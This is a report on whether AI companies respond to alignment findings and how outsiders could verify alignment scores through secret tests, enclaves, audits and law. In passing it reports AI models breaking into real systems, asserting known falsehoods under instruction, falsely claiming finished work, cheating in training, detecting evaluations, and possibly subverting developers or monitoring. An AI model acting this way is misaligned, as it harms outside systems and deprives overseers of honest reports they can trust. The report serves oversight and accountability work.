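AI companies respond to some alignment findings, but the clearest responses so far followed real incidents, public criticism or a rival's promise rather than a published score. It is harder to tell whether customers and investors reward better-aligned models, because buyers who choose a model for its alignment are difficult to distinguish from those who choose it for its price.

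### Alignment on the launch page

A model's launch page gives a rough idea of what the company thinks will sell the model. In *The missing column* (May 2026), the blogger fargento argued that these pages leave alignment out of their comparisons with competitors' models. In fargento's example, the launch page for Claude Opus 4.7, the main table compared the model with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of coding and tool use. An alignment chart further down compared only Claude models.

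Later launches seem to follow the same pattern. In June, Anthropic introduced the main table for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a comparison of their "capabilities" with those of other leading models. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put its section on safety and alignment after those on performance, coding, cybersecurity and science. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* put the subject second to last, before pricing.

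OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2 on measures other than alignment. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI said Astra scored 5.5 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. It also noted that Fable's result left out nine tasks in which a fallback model was used. For alignment, OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with its own GPT-6 Astra.

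System cards give alignment much more space. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has about 50 pages on alignment and, later, about 40 on capabilities. But most customers probably read the launch page or a news story, and news stories can only repeat the comparisons a company makes. Quartz (2026) reported that Opus 5 had done better than earlier Claude models on Anthropic's internal audit, but a reader choosing between Claude and GPT could not have learned from this which was better aligned.

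One reason for the missing column is that Anthropic generally takes its figures for other companies' models from those companies' own results or from public leaderboards. That works for a coding test that everyone runs, but nobody else publishes results on Anthropic's private audit. fargento suggests, less charitably, that the numbers may look bad and that the first company to publish them would suffer while its competitors stayed quiet. Both explanations could be true, although Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some unflattering comparisons with their own older models.

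fargento wants companies to put an alignment number in the main table even if it is a poor one. Developers would then ask about it, researchers would try to build a better one, and companies would compete on it. The post accepts that this is riskier than it is for coding. A company that games a coding benchmark sells a model that codes worse than advertised, while a company that games an alignment benchmark sells a model that looks safe and isn't. fargento still prefers a public measure because many outsiders would test whether the number was real.

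This argument works for a test that outsiders can rerun. A column of private scores would increase the reward for scoring well without letting outsiders check the results. Rewarding a distorted score can do little for alignment or even make it worse.

These companies can match each other closely on a number that customers can check, such as price. In June, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5. On November 9, it offered Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40. About a week later, OpenAI cut its price by 20% and offered GPT-6.2 Astra at the same $8 and $40. Either company may have planned its cut long before. Customers could compare the two offers in seconds, but they couldn't tell which company had improved alignment more because each had used its own tests.

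### What buyers mean by "safety"

fargento suspects that users would change their behavior if they had an alignment number, and would personally choose a less capable but more trustworthy model, especially for agents that run unsupervised. This is plausible, but it is one person's guess, and people often say they would pay for things that they don't end up buying.

The word "safety" covers several different problems, so asking buyers whether they value it would not show whether they respond to alignment findings. Suppose an agent deletes a firm's customer records. The firm has a reliability problem if the agent misunderstood an instruction, a security problem if a criminal tricked it with a hidden message on a web page, and a privacy problem as well if it sent the records to another company before deleting them. Alignment scores are mostly meant to measure whether the agent knew it had no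 permission, or lied about the deletion afterward.

A model can improve on one measure of safety and get worse on another. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be its most robust model so far on an outside test of hidden malicious instructions, but less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a system prompt instructed it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it assessed the harm as low. A bank worried about attackers could reasonably call this model safer than its predecessors, while a newspaper worried about false statements could call it less safe. If both said in a survey that they would pay extra for safety, their answers would reveal very little about the demand for alignment.

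To test whether buyers value honesty separately from performance, researchers could offer them two models with the same speed and success rate, one that falsely claims to have finished its work in 4% of tasks and one that does so in 1%. They could then raise the price of the more honest model until buyers switched to the other. If half the buyers still chose the more honest model at a 10% higher price, that would be good evidence of demand for this part of alignment. But the experiment would only show what buyers do when they believe the numbers, and they might pay much less for a 1% rate reported in the seller's own system card.

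Actual sales are harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less often than Fable 5.2 on Gray Swan's tracker and, according to OpenAI's figures, was far cheaper to run on a professional task. If customers moved from Fable to Astra in December, either difference could explain the move. Stronger evidence would be customers paying extra for a model whose only clear advantage was its alignment, or leaving a company after an alignment incident when its prices and performance had not changed.

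Even customers who care about alignment may have little reason to leave after some incidents, because the harm falls on somebody else. For example, the three break-ins at outside organizations that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 did no harm to a law firm that used Claude to summarize contracts. Markets are generally poor at punishing this kind of harm unless courts or regulators make the company pay for it.

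Investors might care because an incident can lead to lawsuits, new rules and lost contracts. Anthropic was not yet publicly traded when it disclosed its incidents that summer, so investors' reaction could not be measured from a public share price. For a listed company, one could compare the change in its share price with its rivals' on the day the news came out. If its shares fell 5% and its rivals' fell 1%, the 4-point difference might be a response to the incident, but it would combine worries about alignment, security and legal costs.

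Such a fall would also punish the company because its incidents became known, rather than because its model was badly aligned. Anthropic discovered its incidents by searching its own records. If investors or customers penalize a company for disclosing an incident but don't reward it for looking, every company has a reason to search less carefully.

### The Belfer Center's 1,120 findings

The broadest evidence on how companies respond to outsiders comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about the most advanced models.

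The researchers classed 211 of the findings as adverse. An adverse finding had to be an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and describe a possible hazard that the companies' own published safety frameworks would treat as credible. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86.0%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

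They counted a response only if the company had taken a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and had publicly described the step and credited the outside finding. A promise to look into the problem would not count, and neither would a fix that the company announced without saying what had prompted it.

Governments did not compensate for the limited response elsewhere. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), only one of which involved binding action.

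The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, so it can't be read as the share they ignored. A company may fix a problem before releasing the model and never mention it, which could easily have happened with some of the weaknesses that outside firms found in GPT-5.6's safeguards. It may keep a security fix quiet so that attackers don't learn about the vulnerability. It may have found the same problem in its own tests, in which case crediting the outsider would be misleading. Or it may fix the problem in its next model and list the improvement among dozens of others.

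If companies quietly acted on none of the 154 findings, the response rate is 14%. If they acted on half, they responded to 102 of the 179, or 57%. Even the 14% could be too high, since a documented safeguard may not work and a company may credit an outsider for a change it had already planned.

The study also covers more than alignment, because companies' safety frameworks include dangers such as help with biological weapons. The rate for alignment findings alone could be higher or lower. I expect companies to find it harder to point to a specific fix for deception than for a dangerous chemistry answer, because they can block a topic with a filter but have to retrain a model to make it more honest.

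The missing documentation matters even if companies quietly fixed everything, because customers can't favor the company that fixes problems fastest if they can't see who fixed what.

### Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the clearest case of a company revising its own judgment of its models' alignment. Anthropic had disclosed the three break-ins on July 30, and UK AISI had reported the separate incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real developer on August 4. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents.

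No alignment score seems to have made Anthropic raise its risk rating. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic raised the rating because the incidents had made it less certain, despite thinking its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". Anthropic had found the three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, a rate of about 0.002%, which would look excellent on a leaderboard. The break-ins mattered because the models had broken into real systems, which is much stronger evidence than a bad result in a simulation.

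Political pressure could also explain the new rating. US Representative Greg Casar led a demand for information about the incidents on August 10, four days before the rating came out. Anthropic had probably written most of the 186-page risk report by then, but it could still have changed the one-word rating at the last minute. It could also have expected questions from Congress as soon as it disclosed the break-ins. Still, the incidents are the better-supported explanation, since they fit both the timing and the reason Anthropic gave.

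In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three incidents were the only ones. There was a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and which Anthropic did not find until August. METR therefore could not have known about it in March, when it counted the lack of major incidents in that model's favor. Incidents may influence companies more than scores do, but only after somebody discovers them.

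Development continued after the new rating. Axios reports that Anthropic had no plan to release a stronger internal model, called Model 2, but was not slowing its work broadly. Anthropic staff were already using Model 2 heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced an in-depth analysis of the July and August disclosures.

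The next day, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, even though their audit result was slightly worse than Opus 5's and the company had just become less sure about its models' alignment. Anthropic had a fair defense, because Mythos 5, the top-of-the-range model that the new ones replaced, had done even worse.

It is also unclear what score would change the rating. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had never said how much misaligned behavior, or what kind, would count as a sign of dangerous goals. In November the rating was still "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with it, but described Anthropic's risk ratings as judgment calls that the company makes after gathering a lot of data. Judgment is unavoidable here, but customers can't hold Anthropic to a threshold that it hasn't stated.

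News coverage can further obscure alignment findings. SiliconANGLE described the category with the raised rating as covering smaller hazards, but Anthropic's system card describes it as the risk of catastrophic harm. A customer or investor who read only the news story could have thought the change was fairly minor.

### Reviewers, critics and rivals

METR's reviews have led to changes at Anthropic, mostly in what the company writes about its models. For example, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Opus 4.6, and five initially gave answers suggesting that the model might soon be able to replace an entry-level researcher. One of the five did not give a later answer, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as negative. METR listed the miscount as a significant issue, then dropped it from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

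The cause is clear in this case because METR identified the error that the expected correction addresses. The effect is modest, since a more accurate sentence about a survey helps readers judge the risk but doesn't make the model safer. The sentence also concerned capabilities rather than alignment.

Sometimes the reviewer's opinion changes instead. For the March review, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and METR at first had a significant objection to how the company presented the results. Anthropic then privately shared more detail, including that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR downgraded its objection to minor. The public risk report omitted this information, so an outside reader could not have followed METR's reasoning.

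The same review recommended that Anthropic investigate evaluation awareness more deeply. In April, Anthropic published steering experiments on Mythos Preview that addressed that question. The outside review may have led to a better alignment test, but Anthropic may well have already planned the experiments, and the timing alone is not enough to tell.

Public criticism can work faster. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, some of its safeguards changed how the model handled questions about AI research without telling the user. The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* objected. By June 11 Anthropic had switched these questions to a classifier, as it used for other sensitive subjects. Interconnects praised the quick change but thought the company had already damaged users' trust. Interconnects doesn't establish that criticism caused the change,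 though that is the natural explanation. Critics could explain the problem in a sentence, and people didn't need a score to understand why users might object.

Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators probably prompted OpenAI's in September, when Sam Altman matched it soon after Dario Amodei made it. OpenAI also faced other pressures, including its own agents' hack of Hugging Face and the White House's interest in outside evaluation. But Altman's pledge was so close to Amodei's in timing and content that competition best explains why he made it then. Musk and Nadella faced much of the same political pressure and offered only general support.

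This is encouraging evidence that AI companies can compete on something related to alignment. However, they were competing on how open they were to being checked, and neither pledge depended on having the better-aligned model. OpenAI matched the promise within days, but the pilots it announced two months later gave evaluators less than Altman had described. Customers who rewarded the pledge in September would have done so before knowing what evaluators would get.

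### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an index in which outside experts grade AI companies on safety. In December 2024 Anthropic got a C, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D+. By July 2025 Anthropic had risen to a C+, OpenAI to a C and Google DeepMind to a C−.

These grades let readers compare companies, which launch pages don't, and a letter grade is easy for a customer or journalist to understand. But the grades mostly assess a company's practices, such as whether it publishes a safety framework and protects whistleblowers. A company could raise its grade by publishing a policy even if its models deceived users as often as before.

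Rising grades don't show that the index changed anyone's conduct. The experts may have asked different questions or judged the same practices more leniently, and a company that did improve may have been responding to a new law or an incident. The evidence would be stronger if a company lost marks for a particular practice, changed it soon afterward and gave the grade as its reason. Even then, we would learn little about alignment unless the change affected how the company trains or tests its models.

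## What rules and methods would make the scores checkable?

Outsiders could largely check alignment scores if they held some of the tests and could also inspect the company's records. Neither measure would be enough alone. A reader now takes five things on trust: who wrote the tasks, which version of the model took the test, who ran it, who graded it, and who chose to publish the result. Each of the main proposals addresses only some of these. Laws in the EU, Illinois and California help less, because they mostly concern catastrophic risk or whether a company follows its own safety framework.

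### Tests the companies never see

An outside body could write the tasks, keep them secret and grade the results itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a similar plan in July 2026 to supply exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The same approach could work for alignment.

Secret tasks can also show whether a company has trained its model on the public ones. Suppose an outside body writes 1,000 tasks, randomly chooses 500 to publish, and keeps the rest secret. A year later, a new model fails 2% of the public tasks and 6% of the secret ones. The random split made the two halves equally hard, and the gap between 10 failures and 30 is too large to be chance. The most likely explanation is that the model learned the public tasks in training, and the outside body can conclude this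 without seeing any training data.

With a test like this, readers know who wrote, ran and graded the tasks. If the outside body can publish without the company's permission, the company can't hide a bad result. But readers still have to trust the company about which version was tested. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a company could submit one version for testing and sell another, because the version that does best in a test may not be the most useful product. They suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about its design. Someone would still have to confirm that customers get the version with that identifier.

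The tasks are also hard to keep secret. Most commercial models run on the company's servers, so the company receives every question an outsider asks. OpenAI's o3 was therefore tested only on the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, not the fully secret part. An evaluator who tests a model this way must either retire the tasks afterward or trust the company not to keep them.

### Sealing both the model and the test

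In what Bucknall and colleagues call a mutual privacy problem, the evaluator and the company each need something the other wants to keep secret. For example, the evaluator may need to examine the model's internals, while the company may want to see the test tasks before it accepts a bad score.

A secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read, offers a partial solution. The company loads its encrypted model, the evaluator loads the encrypted tasks, and the enclave releases only the results both sides agreed on beforehand. It can also produce a signed record of the software it ran, which helps establish which version was tested.

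*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI had tried enclaves by January 2026, but only with small systems not in commercial use. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial at Google DeepMind. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and protected both the benchmark and the model's weights, according to *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026). That model is commercial but small and fairly old, so the trial is weak evidence of whether the method is practical for the largest models.

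Sealing can also hide grading mistakes. If only the final score leaves the enclave, nobody can read the transcripts and discover that the judge model missed most of the misbehavior. If the evaluator could read the transcripts but the company could not, the company would have no way to contest a mistake.

Secret tasks and enclaves do not prevent evaluation awareness, because a model may still detect that it is being tested even if it has never seen the task.

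### Claims precise enough to fail

A company could also make its own claims easier to check by making them more specific. "Our most aligned model" is too vague to disprove. But if the company said that a particular checkpoint failed fewer than 2% of a fixed set of tasks, or that it had listed every alignment test it ran on that checkpoint, an outsider with access to the records could prove either statement wrong. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report, argued that AI developers should make verifiable claims that others can hold them to, and that this would also reduce the pressure to cut corners to get ahead of competitors.

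Apollo Research is taking this approach at OpenAI, where it is assessing the four claims about whether a model subverts its developers. Some of these claims are much easier to disprove than to prove. A single logged attempt would disprove the claim that a model never tried to subvert its developers during internal use. Logs with no such attempt would support the claim only if the company's monitoring would have caught one, which is a separate claim on the list.

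The claim that training did not reward subversion needs a threshold for how much rewarded subversion would make it false. If training had rewarded subversion in 0.06% of episodes, which was the rate of rewarded cheating in one group of Fable 5.1's exercises, the company could call the claim basically true while its evaluator called it false. They would need to agree on the threshold before checking the claim.

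This method can cover all five matters only if the company makes a claim about each. A company will prefer to make claims it expects will pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and criteria.

Cotra makes a more basic objection, that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She would rather have outsiders investigate those questions as scientists and publish what they find. Companies would benefit too, because their researchers already read competitors' system cards and risk reports for practical ideas but rarely find enough detail to copy a method.

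Her objection is strong for claims about catastrophic risk but weaker for alignment scores, because a failure rate on a fixed set of tasks is already a precise claim. It is still unclear how well that rate predicts the model's behavior elsewhere, and finding out requires the kind of research Cotra describes.

### The four assurance levels

An auditor's approval means little unless readers know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

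| Level | Typical length and access | Could detect | Could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; text access to several versions, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper model access, sample logs, staff interviews | Sloppy practices; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
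| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

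At AAL-1, the auditor can run its own tests but largely takes the company's word for everything else. AAL-2 is the first level at which the auditor would check most of what a published score depends on. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, confirms that the tested model is the one customers use, and can detect whether the company published only its best results.

Suppose a company ran ten alignment tests and published four. An AAL-2 auditor would probably find the other six if their results were still in the company's files. If the company had deleted them, the auditor might not notice, because auditors at this level assume the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-3 auditor would be watching when the company ran the tests. AAL-4 is for cases where the company might tamper even with the auditor's monitoring. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits may eventually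 be necessary to verify an agreement on AI safety between the US and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027, if large investments began soon. Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI is comparable to AAL-2 in length and in some of the access, but it covers much less of the company.

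The difference in coverage matters because an auditor can mistake one part of a company for the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor might correctly find that the main public model is well controlled but miss a riskier internal one. Even the same checkpoint can behave differently after the company changes its system prompt, tools or filters, so Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when something important changes.

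If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should infer that the withheld evidence is unfavorable, as financial auditors do. As with Grossman's apple seller, this gives the company less reason to stay silent.

The paper's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, who would carry out such audits or who promote them. They would benefit from more demand for auditing, but few people know more about how audits are done.

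### Terms for the evaluators

An audit is also only as credible as the terms the auditor works under. AEF-1 is a standard for those terms, and AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) names METR's pilot with four companies among its early uses. The letter, which has more than 100 signatories, sets out five conditions of its own for evaluators who work inside AI companies:

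- The company must not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings.
- Several organizations with different expertise should take part and be free to say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and the company should have only a limited time to request redactions, for narrow reasons.
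- The company must not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have the access of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with employees.

Existing arrangements do not meet some of these conditions. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic looks like the kind of commercial tie that the first condition rules out. OpenAI requires Apollo to involve it before a substantive talk with any employee OpenAI has not approved, which conflicts with the last condition.

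Conditions like these give readers more reason to believe an evaluator who has checked the five matters, but they don't directly settle any of them. The conditions are voluntary, and the AI Evaluator Forum wants such conditions to be increasingly "standardized, codified, and enforced".

### What the EU requires

Companies can voluntarily use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock et al.). The two main exceptions are for a model at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, and for a company that searched for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk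 is acceptable.

The code covers loss of control as well as dangers such as biological weapons, so it can apply to alignment tests. But it has outsiders evaluate the model rather than check the score in a system card. It also calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, as Charnock and colleagues note.

The AI Act itself gives the European Commission stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict the model's sale. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers to a formal request. If the Commission formally asked how a company had produced a score, it could fine the company for a false answer, but the Act does not require every published alignment score to be accurate.

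Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The reported investigations concern the companies' hacking incidents rather than their scores. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over the internal versions that outsiders know least about.

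### Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers, the biggest companies building the most advanced models, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how they use third parties to assess that risk. Developers must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with this part of the law, according to the text quoted by Charnock and colleagues.

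Of these laws, this one comes closest to requiring a regular outside audit, but how much it helps verify alignment scores depends largely on what companies put in their frameworks. If a company promises to test every checkpoint it uses internally, the auditor can ask for proof. But the auditor may have no reason to look at alignment tests that the framework makes no promises about, and a company could pass the audit every year with a badly designed deception test.

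California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A company that invented a sabotage rate in a risk report could break this law. Inflating a score for honesty in everyday conversations probably would not, because that score has little to do with catastrophic risk. The exemption would also protect most companies that chose gentle test scenarios and believed they were adequate. Nobody has to check the statements in advance, so enforcement depends on someone discovering the problem later.

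The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a company weighs the expected fine against the gain, a 10% chance of the maximum fine would deter it from inflating a score only if it stood to gain less than $100,000. A large AI company could gain far more from one big contract, so most of the deterrence would have to come from damage to its reputation.

### Leaks, cost and the shortage of auditors

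Companies worry that deeper access will lead to leaks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to identify seven security risks, ranging from theft of the model to evaluators' accounts that stay open after the work ends. The report, which the British think tank RUSI published with support from Google, recommends matching the controls to the type of access. A thief would learn almost nothing from a list of the tests a company ran, for example.

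An AAL-2 audit would be a modest cost for the leading companies. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars as of early 2025, so a $1 million audit would add a few percent.

Time is a bigger problem. Anthropic released at least four major models between July and November 2026, so an audit that takes several months could describe a model the company has already replaced. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators who are already inside the company when training begins don't need to start again with each release. Contract templates and a dedicated contact at the company would also save time.

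The shortage of qualified evaluators will take longer to fix. The EU code already excuses a company that can't find one, and Illinois's yearly audits will increase demand. If new firms rush to meet that demand, audits could become a formality. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke it, modeled on the US body that oversees the accountants of public companies. Until the field grows, specialists could work together under a lead auditor.

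### Keeping auditors independent

Auditors may also go easy on the companies that choose and pay them, as pollution auditors did in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding. Most of the evidence in system cards comes from tests by the companies or by vendors they select. The paper overstates the problem by saying that safety claims rely entirely on such tests, since UK AISI and outside leaderboards also test models.

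Separate funding would not help evaluators who fear losing access to the models if they speak out. A comment on the LessWrong post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* calls this fear a much better criticism than the movement of staff between companies and evaluators. To speak freely, evaluators would need a right of access that the company can't withdraw. The Commission's powers under the AI Act come closest to this, but they belong to a regulator, not to evaluators in general.

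### Access is not evidence

Companies have promised to give evaluators access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses a different problem, which is how to make sure the results are useful. An evaluator could work inside the company with every transcript and still learn little if the test was poor.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests treating safety evaluations like any other experiment by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurements support. In an example from biology, researchers find less of a protein in treated cells and conclude that the treatment stops cells from producing it. But the cells might be making as much as before and breaking it down faster. AISI faced the same difficulty in explaining why newer Claude models attacked less often in its tests.

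The companies accept the general point. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on a set of tests someone built, and that the claim is only as sound as those tests. METR found in its October study of Anthropic's research that even very good access may not be enough to determine what a result means.

This is a good argument against treating access as proof, but it doesn't justify denying access, because evaluators often need it to find out that a test was weak. They can use it better by deciding beforehand which results would count against the published score. Suppose a judge model flagged 20 of 1,000 transcripts, all correctly, and people reread a random 200 of the 980 it passed. If they found 4 more failures, the judge had probably missed about 20 in total, and the real failure rate would be about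 4% instead of 2%. The company and the evaluator could agree in advance that the company would have to correct its system card after such a result.
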